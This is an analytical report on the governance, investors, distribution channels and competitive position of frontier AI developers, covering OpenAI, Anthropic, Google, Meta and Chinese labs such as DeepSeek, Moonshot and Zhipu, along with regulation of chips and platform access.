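The board's conduct may explain part of the failure. It gave staff few reasons for the dismissal, and a detailed account might have kept some of them on its side. Altman also made concessions. He and Brockman returned without their board seats, and he accepted an outside investigation. The law firm WilmerHale conducted it and concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board. The episode shows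 that staff and an investor can defeat a board with full legal control, but not how often they would succeed.

If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove those directors, because only the trust can do that. But Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. On Mowshowitz's reading, they could also join the founders and overrule the trust by vote. If that reading is right, Anthropic has turned part of the informal power that OpenAI's staff used into a legal right.

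### A shield from investors, or leaders who answer to few people

Supporters of these structures argue that a lab sometimes has to give up money for safety, and that ordinary shareholders would punish it for doing so. Anthropic warned in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions against the "short, medium or long-term financial interests" of the business, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A hostile bidder can't buy control of Anthropic on the stock market while Class F exists, and a fund that wants higher profits can't replace the board.

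Shareholders at other companies often accept limited voting power. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg also cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with such structures beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The voting structure may not have caused the difference, since founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on it.

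Critics reply that shielding leaders from investors also shields them from useful criticism. Reuters, in the Straits Times article, gives the example of Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has long had most of the votes. Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over the same issue. Anthropic divides power among seven founders and a trust, so it is less exposed to one person's mistakes. But the founders have worked together for years, and the trustees choose their own replacements. An outsider who thinks both groups are wrong can appeal to regulators or a court, but has little chance of winning a vote.

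Investors can put commercial pressure on a lab without having votes. Those in OpenAI's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if it failed to restructure within two years. SoftBank could cut its planned 2025 investment to $20 billion if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of that year. Together, these conditions made it very expensive for OpenAI to keep its old structure, though neither gave an investor a board seat.

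At Anthropic, the pressure comes more from competitors. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and it won't slow down the frontier by itself. On listing day Amodei said Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and promised that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible unless making a model safe takes so long that a rival gets ahead. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to increase the pressure on the company's governance.

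### When a lab has acted against a large investor

Both labs have done things that a major investor would have preferred they didn't. In August 2023 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies, competing with Microsoft's AI products. OpenAI's later deals with Amazon, and Anthropic's use of several competing clouds, also took business away from existing investors.

These decisions are good evidence that neither lab takes orders from its investors, but poor evidence that a lab's mission overrides its commercial interests, because each decision brought the lab more customers or more computing power. In some cases the investor also received compensation, as Microsoft did when OpenAI committed in October 2025 to large purchases of Azure services.

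More convincing evidence would be a lab making a costly decision for its mission, against the wishes of its main investors, and sticking to it. Altman's dismissal comes closest. The directors acted without Microsoft's consent and put a multibillion-dollar share sale at risk, but they had to reverse the decision within a week.

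## Following the models to their users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week, and it reaches them mainly through its own app and website. In the first half of the year, Anthropic received almost half of its revenue through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell competing models. A company that stands between a lab and its customers can raise its fee, promote its own model or end the arrangement, even if it owns no shares in the lab.

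### Who controls each route

The table compares four routes from a model to its users. "Another company's product" can be a phone, browser, search engine, office suite or messaging service.

| Route | Who sets the price | Who holds the customer relationship | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer; on phones, also the owner of the app store |
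| Developer's own API | Developer | Developer, with the business that builds on the model | Developer |
| Resale through a cloud | Developer, in Anthropic's case | Both: the developer has the contract, the cloud sends the bill | Either, within their contract |
| Another company's product | Owner of the product | Owner of the product | Either, within their contract |

When Google puts Gemini in its own search engine, one company controls all of this.

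On the API route, most of the risk falls on the businesses that build on a model, because the developer decides how long the model stays available. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions would stop working the same day. A company that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and receives 200 million back pays $650. The same traffic would cost $2,000 on OpenAI's recommended replacement and $200 on the smaller GPT-6 Luna. The company can't keep GPT-5 mini, so it has to find out whether Luna is good enough.

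A customer that buys access to a model through a cloud company avoids a new supplier contract, and the purchase often counts towards spending it has already promised that company. But the cloud company then makes some decisions that the developer would otherwise make. For example, Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models (TecAdmin, *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027*, 2026).

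### How the main companies reach people

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and its audience grew by half over the next eleven months. OpenAI sets the subscription prices and knows who its customers are. Its position is weaker on phones, where Apple and Google control the app stores and can take a commission on subscriptions sold there.

Google has the most places to put a model. It shows AI answers above search results and has built Gemini into Chrome and Android. In July 2025 it reported more than 2 billion monthly users for the search answers, but that figure includes people who only wanted a list of links. The Gemini app, which people have to choose to open, had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025, by Google's count. Google also pays for placement on other companies' devices. One of its executives testified in April 2025 that the company had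 been paying Samsung since January to install Gemini on new phones.

Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant to companies that already use its office software. In January 2026 it reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, compared with more than 450 million paid business seats for the office software. Only about one seat in thirty had the paid assistant, although Microsoft already had contracts with these companies, billed them, and had its software on their employees' screens.

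Copilot also shows how a product's owner can reduce its reliance on one lab. Copilot began with OpenAI's models, and in September 2025 Microsoft added Claude for some tasks, even though those Claude models ran on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft can now send work to a different lab without asking customers to sign anything, which strengthens its bargaining position with both labs.

Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger, and claimed a billion monthly users for it in May 2025. Someone who taps the assistant once while searching for a friend may count as a user, so the figure isn't comparable with ChatGPT's weekly audience. xAI can also reach users through its parent company's products, since SpaceX owns the social network X and a popular coding tool.

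Apple controls access to the iPhone, though it is not a frontier developer. Under an agreement announced in June 2024, Siri can pass a question to ChatGPT if the user agrees. Bloomberg reported that neither company paid the other, so OpenAI's benefit was exposure and the chance to sell subscriptions. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models on Gemini, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Apple said its AI features would continue to run on its own devices and servers.

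Apple's agreements with OpenAI and Google give the two labs different things. A person who uses ChatGPT through Siri knows it is ChatGPT and can sign in to an account. With Gemini, Apple keeps the relationship with the customer, and Google is a paid supplier that Apple could later replace. In search, Google pays Apple instead. It paid about $20 billion in 2022, mostly because each search can bring in advertising.

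### What Anthropic's 48% shows

Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The share was 11% in 2023 and 32% in 2024, and it reached 47% in 2025 through Amazon and Google alone, Reuters found in the confidential version of the filing. Because the 2026 figure also includes Microsoft, the combined share of Amazon and Google rose by at most one percentage point. The cloud companies' share of revenue therefore levelled off after 2025, but the revenue they brought in grew from $2.16 billion in all of 2025 to about $7.8 billion in the first six months of 2026.

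The cost of this route seems to have risen much faster. In 2025 Anthropic paid the platforms about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar of sales through them. Hindustan Times reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, and its total sales, marketing and partnership costs were $3.2 billion. If all the fees were for sales through the three clouds, they came to 35 to 41 cents per dollar of those sales.

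That range may be too high, because sales partners include other companies and some of the fees could be a share of Anthropic's direct sales. Press reports described terms of that kind in the early partnerships. Even so, fees grew at least sevenfold while cloud sales grew less than fourfold, which suggests that the partners now take a larger cut.

How much Anthropic would lose without the clouds depends on how much of the spending would move elsewhere, so the 48% is a poor measure of it. Suppose one of the clouds brings in 20% of revenue and stops selling Claude. If three quarters of the affected spending moves to another cloud or to Anthropic's own API, Anthropic loses 5% of its revenue and saves some fees. If only a quarter moves, it loses 15%. Anthropic has some protection because it sets the prices and has its own contracts with these customers. But the cloud companies collect the money,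 and at the end of 2025 they were responsible for 60% of the $909 million that customers owed.

The percentage also leaves out a large part of Anthropic's dependence on its cloud suppliers. A customer who buys directly from Anthropic still gets answers computed largely on Amazon's or Google's chips. A supplier that cut off computing could interrupt sales through every channel, while one that removed Claude from its catalogue would affect only its own customers.

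According to NDTV Profit, Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, so the figure does not show control either. The leverage is commercial, and Anthropic warned in its filing that the cloud companies could favour their own models.

A few large customers may matter as much as any sales channel. Two unnamed customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Its customer base has broadened since then. About 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million in the year to September 2026, according to Rijo.

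OpenAI's net accounting would make the same reliance on partners look smaller. If a lab sells $50 directly and $50 through a partner that keeps $10 of it, partner sales are 50% of revenue on Anthropic's method and 44% on OpenAI's.

### When a lab withdraws its model

Labs can cut off access too. In June 2025 Anthropic restricted Claude in Windsurf, the coding tool that OpenAI was then trying to buy. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company got less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

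Two months later Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to its API, after finding that OpenAI staff had used Claude for internal testing before a major launch. AI Central's *Access Revoked* attributes both decisions to Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing AI systems. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, which still belonged to its founders and investors and made a tool that brought Anthropic business. Kaplan's explanation is simpler, and Windsurf regained access to Claude after Cognition bought it.

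OpenAI made a similar decision about Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and said it would not supply future models. The contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought the company and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

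OpenAI's complaint about copying was more than a pretext, because the customer's owner has admitted to it in court. But OpenAI may also have had other reasons, since it competes with Cursor and xAI and had just been through a lawsuit with Musk.

Cursor had 76 days to prepare for losing access to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said they handled only about 5% of its traffic, though the company had an interest in reassuring its users. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic responded on the day of the announcement by promising more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

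The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended access on the day it was due to end and announced a new agreement on 2 December, by which time SpaceX had renamed the tool Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement comes with a promise of stronger protections on how the models and their output may be used, and that OpenAI will supply the GPT-6 models, including Astra. Neither company published the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats a guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its share listing, but nobody has confirmed it.

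Brookings argues that owners of closed models can use their APIs to shape the market and limit competitors. The cases of Windsurf and Cursor only partly support this. A lab can cause a tool a lot of trouble at short notice, particularly if customers chose the tool for that lab's model. It has much less power over a tool that already offers several good models, and it loses revenue to a rival lab each time it withdraws access.

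### Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Until January 2026, people could use WhatsApp to talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke. Help Net Security's *EU targets Meta over WhatsApp AI access restrictions* (2026) reports that on 15 October 2025 Meta announced new business terms barring general-purpose assistants, and that from 15 January Meta's own assistant was the only one left. A shop could still use AI to answer customers' questions, because the ban covered only companies whose main service was the assistant.

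Italy's competition authority acted first, opening an investigation into Meta in July 2025 and imposing temporary measures that December, according to StartupCafe's *Comisia Europeană transmite Meta (Facebook) că trebuie să permită AI-urile terțe*. The European Commission opened a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area the same month and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026. The Commission considered Meta "likely to be dominant" in consumer messaging and thought that reserving WhatsApp's more than three billion users for one assistant would harm small entrants most.

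Meta answered that WhatsApp is not an important channel for AI assistants because people can find them in app stores, on websites and on their devices (AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*). This is largely true for ChatGPT. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 50 million people had used it through WhatsApp, a small number compared with its weekly audience. The argument is less convincing for a little-known assistant, which may depend on appearing where people already spend their time.

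Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, which the Commission judged too high for them to stay in business. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five days, according to Stan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

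Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Half of the companies that complained are American (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*), so Meta is right that the order doesn't only help small European firms. The Commission published its full decision in October, rejecting Meta's claims that access was unnecessary and that technical strain justified the ban (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The Commission had still not ruled on whether Meta broke the law.

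The case shows what a platform company can do to a competitor's access. Meta removed every rival with three months' notice, and they regained access only because regulators intervened. The EU order did not protect users outside Europe.

### The remedies in the Google search case

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default. His remedies ruling of 2 September 2025 also covered Gemini, because he did not want Google to repeat with AI assistants what it had done with search. It forbids Google to:

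- sign exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app
- require a phone maker to install Gemini in order to license Google's app store
- tie payments for one of these products to the placement of another
- make payments conditional on keeping a product in place for more than a year

Google may still pay phone makers for placement. A phone maker that takes Google's money for installing Gemini can also put ChatGPT beside it, but doesn't have to. If Gemini brings in $10 of advertising per phone and a rival assistant earns $4 from subscriptions, Google can outbid the rival for the better position. Annual contracts would let the rival bid again each year.

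The restrictions also apply only to Google's agreements with other companies. Google can keep building Gemini into its own search engine and browser. Judge Mehta refused to make it sell Chrome and let it keep Android.

The Justice Department had at first also wanted Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would harm it and reduce competition. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand and asked instead for advance notice of new AI investments. The ruling therefore left Google as both an investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models.

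Google must share some search data and supply search results to qualified competitors, which could help AI companies whose assistants need to look things up. The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google still didn't have to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualify (MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026)). In late October the two sides were still arguing over the details, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

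Both sides appealed. Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment, or at least to deny the data to companies such as OpenAI, since generative AI products did not exist in the period the case covered. The enforcers want a stricter remedy. In July they asked the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026), and in October the states asked for a ban on paying for default placement (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

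Google filed its last brief on 19 October (Koenig, 2026, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*). Google and the Justice Department had jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), so a decision before 2027 is unlikely.

### Whether distribution favours the platform companies

Gemini gained little on ChatGPT, if anything, in the year to early 2026, which suggests that a place on the screen is not enough to win users quickly. By the companies' own counts, ChatGPT grew from 400 million weekly users to 900 million, and the Gemini app from about 350 million monthly users to 750 million, so both roughly doubled. A monthly count is more generous than a weekly one because it includes people who open an app once and don't come back.

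Copilot's small share of paid seats also suggests that people will seek out an assistant they prefer, and that employers won't necessarily pay for one just because they already buy from its supplier.

Platform companies have an advantage with people who don't care much which assistant they use. Someone who gets a good enough answer above the search results has no reason to open ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's user count doesn't show this kind of loss. A platform company can also survive a year with weak models. Meta's models were far behind the leaders at the end of 2025, but everyone who used its apps still saw its assistant, which could later run on a better model. An independent lab with a model that weak would probably have lost most of its customers.

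Cloud providers can earn money from business customers even when those customers choose a competitor's model. Google would rather sell Gemini, but it still gets a fee and a payment for computing when a customer chooses Claude through its cloud. OpenAI's reach with consumers protects it from this to some extent. Anthropic is more exposed because it sells mostly to businesses.

On balance, distribution favours the platform companies, though less than their user counts suggest. OpenAI still built the largest audience of any independent lab, but it launched ChatGPT in 2022, when no platform company had a comparable assistant in its products. A new lab would have to win users from ChatGPT and from the free assistants already on their phones.

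## Applying the tests to the Chinese developers

China has nine main AI developers. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Xiaomi are platform companies, and their model teams are units of a larger business. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax started as separate companies, and no larger technology firm owns them. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu were at the frontier in mid-2026, with DeepSeek and Xiaomi on the borderline.

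### The platform companies

The five platform companies can pay for their models out of other profits, and each has its own way to reach users. ByteDance, which created TikTok, makes Doubao, China's most widely used chatbot at the end of 2025. Tencent can put its Hy models into WeChat, Baidu can put ERNIE into its search engine, and Xiaomi can put MiMo on its phones. Alibaba, which has its own cloud and chips, is the most like Google.

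In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the largest Chinese models, has 2.8 trillion. Start-ups have to compete for customers with large companies like Alibaba, and they have often taken investment from them.

### Who has paid for the start-ups

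At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had no outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had financed it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer (Techzine, *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros*, 2026). Moonshot had just raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, and Zhipu and MiniMax were about to list in Hong Kong.

| Lab | Main known backers | Latest valuation found | Stock-market listing |
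|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang; Tencent (20 billion yuan); CATL (15 billion yuan) | $91.7 billion, autumn 2026 | Preparing one in Shanghai |
| Moonshot | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan | About $50 billion, October 2026 | Planned in Hong Kong for early 2027 |
| Zhipu | Public shareholders | $66 billion, September 2026 | Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders, Alibaba | Passed $30 billion after listing | Hong Kong, January 2026 |

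DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026, including 20 billion from Liang himself. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports a second round of 105.5 billion yuan in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. Tencent invested 10 billion yuan in each round. The battery maker CATL invested 5 billion in the first and 10 billion in the second.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the size of the second round. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports, citing company registration records, that the new investors' partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. Dividing the reported 105.5 billion yuan by the reported valuation gives 17.1%, so the two press figures are consistent with the registry, though this doesn't prove either one. At the reported valuations, Tencent's two investments give it a stake of just under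 4%.

Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is probably much larger. Alibaba reported in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company for roughly $800 million. Later investors have diluted that stake, and the current figure may stay private until the prospectus appears, because Moonshot filed its listing application confidentially. By September 2026 Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say* (2026).

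The start-ups share several investors. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax while building its own Hy models. Alibaba has backed Moonshot and MiniMax while building Qwen. Meituan, a food-delivery company, and the state-owned China Mobile have each backed DeepSeek and Moonshot. These overlaps create the same information risk as Google's stake in Anthropic.

It is harder to say how much of this money returns to the investors as payment for computing, because neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot has published a list of purchase commitments like Anthropic's. An unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) says Moonshot prefers to rent computing from overseas providers, which suggests that Alibaba has not tied Moonshot to its cloud.

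### Who controls DeepSeek

DeepSeek's investors bought a share of its profits but almost no say in its decisions. *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, in The Standard, cites reporting by The Information that investors in the June round paid into a limited partnership managed by Liang, accepted a five-year ban on selling and received no votes. The second round also gave investors no votes. A company 99% owned by Liang kept 0.0001% of the new partnership. That stake is worth almost nothing as an investment, but the manager of a limited partnership can control the partnership's shares however little the manager has invested.

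CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026) puts Liang's control at about 84%, but that figure more likely measures his share of the profits before the first funding round. At that time he held 34% of DeepSeek directly and managed the partnership that held the other 66%, so he controlled all the votes.

The exception in CIW's title is the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that bought shares in DeepSeek directly and kept its votes. Its stake is too small to support CIW's conclusion that a firm dealing with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and the Chinese government. The fund paid about 1 billion yuan for roughly 0.25 per cent of the company, which the second round diluted to about 0.2 per cent, and Liang can outvote it on anything.

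A small state holding can still carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. DeepSeek's articles of association would show whether the fund has similar rights, but DeepSeek has not published them. On the available evidence, DeepSeek is an independent lab under its founder's control, and no platform investor could overrule him.

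### What the listed labs' accounts show

Zhipu and MiniMax have to publish accounts, so their finances are easier to check. MiniMax's prospectus reported revenue of about $53 million and a loss of $512 million for the first nine months of 2025, although much of the loss was on paper, from revaluing investors' shares. Before the listing, Alibaba held a little over 13% of MiniMax and Tencent held under 3%, too little for either to control the company by votes alone. About 70% of Zhipu's research spending in the first half of 2025 went on computing, according to its prospectus.

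A year later, Zhipu's half-year revenue had grown fivefold to 953.9 million yuan ($142 million), and its research spending had risen by about a third to 2.1 billion yuan. It lost 2.07 billion yuan. MiniMax's revenue in the same six months was $116.6 million, almost four times what it was a year earlier, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

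Both labs look larger by run rate. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports end-of-August annual recurring revenue of $1.6 billion for Zhipu and $800 million for MiniMax. If Zhipu's figure is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, the company sold about $133 million of services in August, nearly as much as in the first half of the year. That would be very fast growth even for this industry, and only the full-year accounts can confirm it.

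Moonshot publishes no accounts. *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who put its annual recurring revenue at $300 million in June and $1 billion by early October. Verdict's *Chinese chatbot maker Moonshot AI secures $2bn new funding* reports revenue of more than $200 million "in April". This must also be an annual rate, because that much revenue in one month would be more than $2.4 billion a year, over eight times the June figure.

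Zhipu has also changed what it sells. In the first half of 2025, 84.8% of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own machines. A year later, 86.5% came from its API and online platform, according to 吕倩's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026). The API business went from a small gross loss to a gross margin of 24.6%, still well below the 50% Zhipu used to earn overall. Online sales require computing power for every answer, and Zhipu admits that shortages at busy times have hurt its service. 联合早报's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026) adds that Zhipu and MiniMax lack the resources to match Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba in a price war.

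### What the Chinese state decides

The state's clearest power is over domestic launches. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The company has to test the model's answers for banned content, including political content. A model that fails can't launch in China, whoever owns the developer.

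The state can also stop the sale of a developer. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators reviewed the deal on security grounds and forced the companies to reverse it. American authorities can block foreign takeovers too, but China stopped this sale even though Manus had already left the country.

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and require a licence for the other 26, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). Companies have had to register exports of any of these technologies since the day of the announcement. Registration also applies when a foreign company takes control of the technology's owner, so it covers cases like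 Manus.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which would bring a large model's core technology under the licence rule:

- training with at least 10²⁶ operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten for performance, usage, safety or certain other measures

The last threshold could cover almost any Chinese model at the frontier. The Straits Times describes a narrower rule, which would apply only if the developer also trained the model on "important data", a legal category for information whose release could harm national security or the economy. The final text will have to settle which version applies, and therefore whether the rule covers a few models or most of the best ones.

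The draft would not restrict most foreign business. A Chinese company could still sell access to a restricted model through an app or API, and the rule would not cover open-source technology that is already public. The ministry also promised automatic licences for some open-source exports. A week after the announcement, an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and received approval for open release and overseas use, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026).

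State investment has also grown. Besides the AI fund, the October investors in DeepSeek included China Mobile, China Telecom and the brokerage Citic Securities. China Mobile and a Citic entity each supplied about 7.7% of the round, or some 8 billion yuan. Each of these investments was far larger than the AI fund's stake but carried no voting rights. China Mobile had already joined Moonshot's $2 billion round in May.

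Informal direction is much harder to establish. In early 2025 American newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States and that some DeepSeek staff faced travel limits. Two people told Reuters that Moonshot had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China to win approval for its listing. These reports describe pressure on a company's people or structure, but they don't show officials choosing what a lab researches or when it releases a model.

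The state has also investigated labs it might be expected to favour. In September 2026 the internet regulator opened an inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot after Anthropic, which competes with both, accused them of passing sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that the inquiry did not focus on Alibaba, although Anthropic had accused it of a larger campaign. This could be favouritism towards a platform company, or the regulator may care more about leaked user data than about copying.

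The Chinese state can therefore veto domestic launches and foreign sales, a power no platform investor has over these labs. This counts as control over particular decisions under the definition used for OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence doesn't show that the state runs the labs day to day.

### Chips at home and computing abroad

Chinese developers can train models on Nvidia chips already in the country, on domestic chips or on chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10²⁶, a level xAI passed with Grok 3 in early 2025.

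The US had long restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says a department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

The rule requires a licence when a data centre anywhere gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' rated speed. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share their workloads count as one, and that access through an intermediary also counts. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company faces the same limit.

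The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their rated speed, those chips would take a little over two years to complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule would make the largest Chinese runs impractical at a single site without a licence. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take only four to five months, so smaller models and fine-tuning remain possible below the limit.

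The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data-centre operators that already supply Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect won't show before mid-February 2027.

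Moonshot is more exposed than most. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, and that the capacity available in China couldn't replace it. Moonshot had already dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but one source thought the rule could delay it until 2027.

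Domestic chips help, but it is unclear how much. DeepSeek's V4 runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), and Zhipu said it had tested GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips. Running or testing a finished model is easier than training one, so these examples don't show that Chinese chips can support a frontier training run. Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, so outsiders can't calculate how much training capacity they add.

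American labs are also a kind of unwilling supplier. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu among the developers responsible. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's design. But Reuters' sources said better defences against distillation had slowed both Moonshot and Zhipu. If the sources are right, the Chinese labs' low costs depended partly on access that their American rivals can cut off.

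The new rule will probably widen the gap between the platform companies and the start-ups. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own large data centres in China and can give their own models priority there. A start-up that relies on rented foreign chips would have to wait for capacity in China, perhaps in a competitor's data centre.

### Why so many firms release their weights

Moonshot kept its first Kimi models closed, but released the weights of Kimi K2 in July 2025, after DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with cheap open models early that year. Liang told DeepSeek's new investors in 2026 that he would keep building open-source models and put research ahead of short-term profit.

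Open weights let Chinese developers reach foreign customers despite having little computing power and few data centres abroad. An American company can download Kimi or GLM and run it on servers it already rents, so the developer doesn't have to supply the chips and the customer's data doesn't have to go to China. ChinaTalk also credits openness with winning foreign users' trust, since they can inspect the weights and the model's design.

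American companies use these models. Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and Coinbase's chief executive said the company had nearly halved its AI spending by steering staff towards cheaper models, including Kimi and GLM, according to Asianet Newsable's *Watch Out OpenAI, Anthropic*.

The developer can end up with many users and little money. *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) describes open-weight AI as loss-making even as investors bid up Moonshot's valuation. Moonshot has been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which all resell Claude, about a share of the revenue if they host Kimi K3. Zhipu has considered similar deals. If the deals go through, the Chinese start-ups will depend on American platform companies to earn money abroad, much as Anthropic does.

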